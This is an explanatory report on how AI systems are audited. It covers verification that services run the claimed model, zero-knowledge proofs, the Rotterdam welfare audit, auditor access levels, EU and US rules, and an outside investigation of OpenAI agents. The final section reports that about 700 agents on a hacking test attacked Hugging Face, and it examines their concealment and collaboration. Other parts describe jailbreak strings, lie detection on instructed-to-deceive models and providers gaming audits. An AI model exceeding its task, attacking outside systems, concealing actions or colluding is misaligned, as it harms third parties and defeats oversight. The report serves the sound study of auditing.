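*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by checking one token at a time. The auditor feeds a recorded request and its answer into a trusted copy of the model, then checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. An early difference therefore can't carry over into later comparisons. The copy uses the same random seed as the live service, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

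When two tokens differ, the auditor measures how close the choice was. The model gives each possible token a score ℓ, and the sampler adds random noise g multiplied by the temperature T. If the copy prefers token a and the record contains token b, the gap is:

gap = (ℓ_a + T × g_a) − (ℓ_b + T × g_b)

Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 5 suggests a different model, seed or setting. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from servers known to be correct. With only 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly when a provider had quantised a model to 4 bits (stored its weights with less precision to save money). Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers allowed for two types of chip, they had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one of their models.

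An auditor needs the model's weights to replay recorded requests, plus either the seed or answers generated at temperature zero. Replay suits a joint audit because it can use ordinary customers' requests, which a dishonest operator could not recognise as tests beforehand. The operator could still hand over only the records whose answers match the replay.

Agents also depend on web pages, tool results and other inputs that change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a system that records all of these and reports how often the model takes the same action again, without claiming to reproduce the run exactly.

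### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

If the auditor cannot replay records, they can compare the overall pattern of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy and from the service. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, then calculate:

distance = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

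Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the sources were the same, it would be about zero. To test whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 4.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in the text, and several levels of quantisation. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would have.

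A flag does not prove that a service is worse or that its provider cheated. The provider may have quantised the model or made a mistake in the sampling code. On a set of programming tasks, services that differed more in their text also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results when they tried the test on 8-bit quantisation alone. Its power stayed below 20% for smaller models. With larger models, when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged it hardly more often than it would flag an honest provider. The formula explains much of this, because the distance shrinks with the square of the share of substituted answers:

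0.2² = 0.04, or 4% of the full distance

A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, since the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a false one.

Later papers propose ways to make these checks cheaper or harder to evade. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the one-token answers that services give to trivial prompts, so that customers can monitor many services for cents. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret test material and check only the reasoning summaries that users see.

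*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary operations can break the link between a tested model and a served one, even when the provider is honest and still considers them the same. An auditor should therefore record the date of a match and repeat the comparison after changes to the service.

### What zero-knowledge auditing can prove

A bank that refuses to let outsiders see its model can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private information that went into it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for using such proofs in audits, with a credit-risk model as its main example.

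The bank first commits to the model by publishing a hash of the files that define the calculation. It also publishes a hash that covers the whole list of approved inputs. Software then turns the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, written as a function C. For each score y, the bank proves that it knows secret values w, such as the weights, for which:

C(x, w) = y

x is the public information, including the two hashes. The auditor can check that the committed model produced the score from an approved input, without seeing the weights or the applicants' data. A matching file hash alone would not show that the bank used the file for that calculation.

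For a credit model with 7,800 parameters, producing a proof took about 0.7 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds, while running the model normally took about 7 millionths of a second. For large language models, proofs still take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. A company can instead prove a random sample of its results, but the auditor then gets only statistical assurance about the rest.

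The proof does not show that the model is accurate or fair. An auditor could ask for a separate proof of a fairness measure, but someone would still have to choose the measure and the data. The conversion to additions and multiplications also changes the numbers by up to 0.1% in current tools, which could matter for an applicant very close to the 12% limit.

The proof also doesn't show which model the bank uses for its customers. A bank could keep producing proofs about the approved model while running a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and recommend closing it with hardware attestation or signed logs. If the proof covers only the risk estimate, the bank in the loan example could produce valid proofs with all four faults still in place.

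### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud audit

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an unusually complete joint audit in March 2023. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city gave them the source code and, after long negotiations, the trained model. It refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in a web page of charts.

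Reading this material revealed several problems. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of the WIRED article, reports that 54 of the model's 315 variables were caseworkers' subjective judgements. The city had coded one comment field as 1 if a caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The code also contained a bias test that the city confirmed it had never run, although it had run similar tests.

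None of this showed how the model treated particular people, because the model combined 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. To find out, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. The average gap between the sexes was about twice as large in this test as in the original data, where other differences between men and women had partly hidden it.

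The test gave the opposite result for parents. In the original data, their share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child and changed only related characteristics, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from other characteristics that parents tended to share. Giving people poor Dutch instead of good Dutch had a much larger effect, making them about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

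The testers needed the code to design these experiments properly. Braun and colleagues used the code and the data to find more than 130 rules linking the variables, such as one that a person with children must count as a parent. Without these rules, the tests would have included many people who could not exist.

The audit had important gaps. The city withheld the record of who had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups. They ran the model on its training data, where about half the people had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, and this affected the cut-off for high risk. When they gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, 26% scored above the cut-off based on the training data, but nearly 50% scored above their estimate of the real one. The city had also stopped using the model, so they could not test it in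 operation and had to trust that the file they had was the model the city had used.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had already suspended the model in 2021, so the investigation did not cause that decision. Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an official entry last changed in July 2024, says the city has also given up developing a replacement because it could not rule out discrimination. The entry's machine-translated English version also says the old model did not use age, which appears to be wrong because the city's own evaluation ranked age as by far the most important variable.

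The city has since revised its rules. *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) requires staff to consider not using an algorithm at all, register each algorithm with its risks and performance requirements, and assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The framework also requires periodic checks of these safeguards, but leaves practical details, including how to deal with bias, to later guidance.

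## How much access do auditors need, and what do they get?

The journalists in Rotterdam had the code, the model and, by accident, the training data. Outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems have usually had much less access. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that all the voluntary outside audits of leading systems that they knew of had relied on black-box access, with at most limited documentation. They argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit, but developers have several reasons for refusing to give more.

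### The case for deeper access

An auditor with a model's weights can use gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than a black-box tester, who has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. On language models, this search often produces strings of apparent gibberish that make the model ignore its safety training and that a person typing questions would almost never find. However, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on openly available models, so a tester without the weights can sometimes reuse those attacks.

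Deeper access also lets auditors study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison when asked, a black-box tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. The model's own refusals may not last. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Auditors can check for this only if they are allowed to train the model.

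Looking inside a model might also help to show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter each user's politics. Questioning the chatbot can turn up examples of this but can't rule it out. If the model's activations contain no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But an auditor who finds no trace may have used too weak a method.

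Source code, data and internal documents also help auditors. Setting up a training experiment on a large model can take weeks or months of trial and error, but auditors can avoid this if they have the developer's code and settings. The developer's own test results show them which tests they don't need to repeat. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

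The evidence for this is uneven. Most of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite concern weights and activations, and in the AuditBench comparison the best tool needed only black-box access. For source code, Casper and colleagues mostly offer arguments and examples. The faults that engineers have since found in training pipelines are better evidence, because testers had little chance of noticing many of them.

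### Companies' objections and the proposed remedies

Developers worry most about leaks. Source code could show competitors how a company trains its models, and anyone with the weights could run a model without its safeguards. Training data and logs may contain personal information. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also limit access because an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so damage a company's reputation or make it legally liable.

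Google made a different argument in 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is mostly right about how a trained model behaves, since the code alone cannot show that. But an auditor also has to judge whether a reported score is meaningful, and the script that chose a model by its test score is good evidence on that.

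Black-box access carries some of the same risks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary queries to extract a model's training data, work out some of its internal characteristics and copy its abilities into another model.

One way to prevent leaks is to give auditors a restricted interface that lets them run tests on the weights but not copy them. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, writes the tests there, and sends them to the developer to run on the real model and data. An auditor could check a training pipeline in much the same way, by writing a program that lists every case where reward code receives the model's reasoning. The auditor would still need some assurance that the developer ran the program on the real pipeline.

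Deciding which results are safe to release is also hard. Casper and colleagues say that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

Auditors can instead work at the developer's offices, on machines they cannot take away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then prepare its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects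 both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that the public does not use.

Contracts can add confidentiality duties for auditors and penalties for breaching them. Financial auditors already work under such rules. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules for AI auditors could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level posed by a developer's own staff. Staff may even pose the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

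These remedies address the objection about leaks fairly well, at least for on-site work. They do less about cost, since someone has to build the secure environment and answer the auditors' questions, and they do nothing to reassure a company that fears what the auditors will find. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

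### Can more queries replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what access is worth. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task with whatever information the auditor had. They then varied three resources:

- **Access:** At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added activations from the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.
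- **Queries:** They changed how many of the model's answers the auditor could collect.
- **Computing power:** They changed the number of parameters in the probe.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
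| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

A fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Collecting more answers reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

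This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's answers. Suppose a lender's model approves half the applicants in each of two groups. An auditor who compares two applicants from each group will typically misjudge the gap by about 50 percentage points, and one who compares 50 from each group by about 10. A company that offers a fairness auditor 20 queries and a look at the hidden layers would therefore help more by offering additional queries instead of the hidden layers.

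For the second task, the researchers imagined a developer who answers a query by secretly running the model on a different input, the closest one that gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence. When the probe saw only predictions, its AUC (the measure used in the sepsis studies) stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

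Those gains bring the average AUC to only about 0.69, though the average includes probes with very few queries or parameters. The hypothetical developer also handed over the real activations for the substituted input, and a developer who expected the check might fake those too. An auditor with the weights could rerun the query and compare the answers, but Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights for future work.

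For the third task, the language models had to classify statements as true or false, and in some conversations the system prompt instructed them to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong with this instruction but right without it. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 replies and that one layer, the probe reached an AUC of 0.92. With 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, it reached 0.90, so 30 times as many replies almost made up for the missing access. With 3,000 replies and one layer, it reached 0.98. With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

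The benefit of full access varied from model to model. The AUC from the text of the replies alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access raised the AUC by 0.08 for Gemma and by 0.21 for Mistral's model. A rule about access based on tests of Gemma would therefore underestimate the access needed to audit Mistral's model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With full access and 3,000 replies, their AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one new kind of lie, models changed their answer to a question under pressure from a harmful request. On these lies the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, and adding hidden layers tended to worsen the results. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned details specific to their training lies. Real auditors seldom know beforehand what kind of lie to look for, so the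 figure of 0.98 is probably a poor guide to how well they would do.

The paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs by test-set score, which makes the auditor look better than a single attempt would. But a different audit method might do better than these probes with the same resources.

The most important limit for source-level inspection is that Goyal and colleagues varied access to model internals but not to source code. They gave no probe the training code or reward code, and the tasks did not involve finding faults in a pipeline. A company or regulator therefore cannot use the results to judge whether source code is worth more or less than 3,000 extra queries. To measure that, researchers could plant known faults in several training pipelines, then give some auditors the code and others only the finished models.

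The closest evidence is the hidden-objective auditing game, in which the only team to fail had no access to the model's weights or training data. But only four teams took part, and the extra access that helped the other three was to weights and training data, not source code.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who reports finding no problems should also report how much they could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level includes all the access of the levels below it, and the costs are their very rough estimates.

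| Level | What the auditor sees | What can still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through black-box access, with its written reasoning, word probabilities and the option to turn off filters; a few internal documents; the company's statements about training | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
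| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; part of the training data; incident records; staff from several departments | Problems in anything the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; any system, process or decision the auditor asks to examine | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
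| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure; deployment settings; facilities, at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The list does not include source code at any level. An auditor could clearly insist on it at AAL-3, which gives authority to examine any system or process. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to accept what the company says about its training, which may be wrong even if the company is honest. For example, before Anthropic discovered its reward-code error, it could have said in good faith that it did not train on Claude's reasoning. At AAL-2, a modest sample of training logs would probably have revealed the error, if the logs recorded what the reward code received and the auditor thought to check.

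From AAL-2 upwards, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one deployed to users. At AAL-3, they monitor continuously for changes, and a certificate becomes invalid if something important changes.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, all depending on investment. By their estimates, the first level that would clearly cover source code was not yet practical.

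### When can European authorities demand source code?

The EU's AI Act gives some government bodies a legal right to source code, but as a last resort. The relevant text is the European Commission's *Article 74*, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, are entitled to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. To get the source code as well, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

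1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority must keep what it learns confidential. Private auditors and outside researchers get no right to the code under these provisions.

Suppose the bank in the loan-screening example is in the EU and its model counts as high-risk. The national financial supervisor would normally oversee it. The supervisor could discover from the data and documentation that the count of debt-collection calls reveals the outcome, and it could find by testing the model that self-employed applicants do worse. To see the line of code that turns blanks into zeros, it would have to argue that it needs the code to assess compliance. The bank might reply that the test results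 already settle whether the model complies and that the code would only explain those results.

The second condition is easiest to meet when testing has found something that needs explaining. A silent fault in the training code can leave the results looking ordinary, which makes it hard to argue that testing was insufficient. The authority could still meet the condition by exhausting the other checks, but that takes time.

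The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. It left the conditions for accessing source code unchanged but postponed the requirements that authorities would check using that code. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Until then, authorities will have little reason to use their power to access source code.

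The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. The new *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority over those systems. The Office can also inspect companies' premises and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Its exclusive authority does not cover several areas, including law enforcement, border management and the financial institutions covered by Article 74. A separate section of the Act covers enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

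### The White House accord

In the United States, the leading developers have promised to hire auditors, but the promise is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The White House's four-point AI accord commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

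None of the four commitments specifies what the auditor may see. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software runs correctly without examining how the company trained the monitored model. The phrase "as intended" also lets the company decide what the controls should do, so an auditor who keeps to that wording might approve a control that works as designed but detects the wrong thing.

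Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed at a meeting with the administration on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By then, they are also to announce a process for controls that monitor their models and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and the White House says they will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract for an audit at AAL-1 or below.

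### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what outsiders can get from a cooperative company after a serious incident. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

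The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
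7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers could request data, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They therefore relied mostly on logs, without inspecting the training pipeline or running behavioural tests on the main model. The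 logs were good evidence of what the agents had done, but not of what in their training had led them to do it.

The original plan was a two-day visit. On that visit and the next, the researchers worked with about 285 selected transcripts. In their draft reports, they pointed out what the data lacked, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding, so a report based on only the first two days would have been much weaker.

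Three people could not read that much material, so they had AI agents analyse it, using around $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. Some entire AAL-1 audits might cost that much. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

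METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by those conclusions, but acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and that worries about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

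Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI chose those advisers too. Goyal and colleagues add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly, largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The researchers from METR and Redwood had no legal right to any of the transcripts, and could return for the later visits only because OpenAI invited them.
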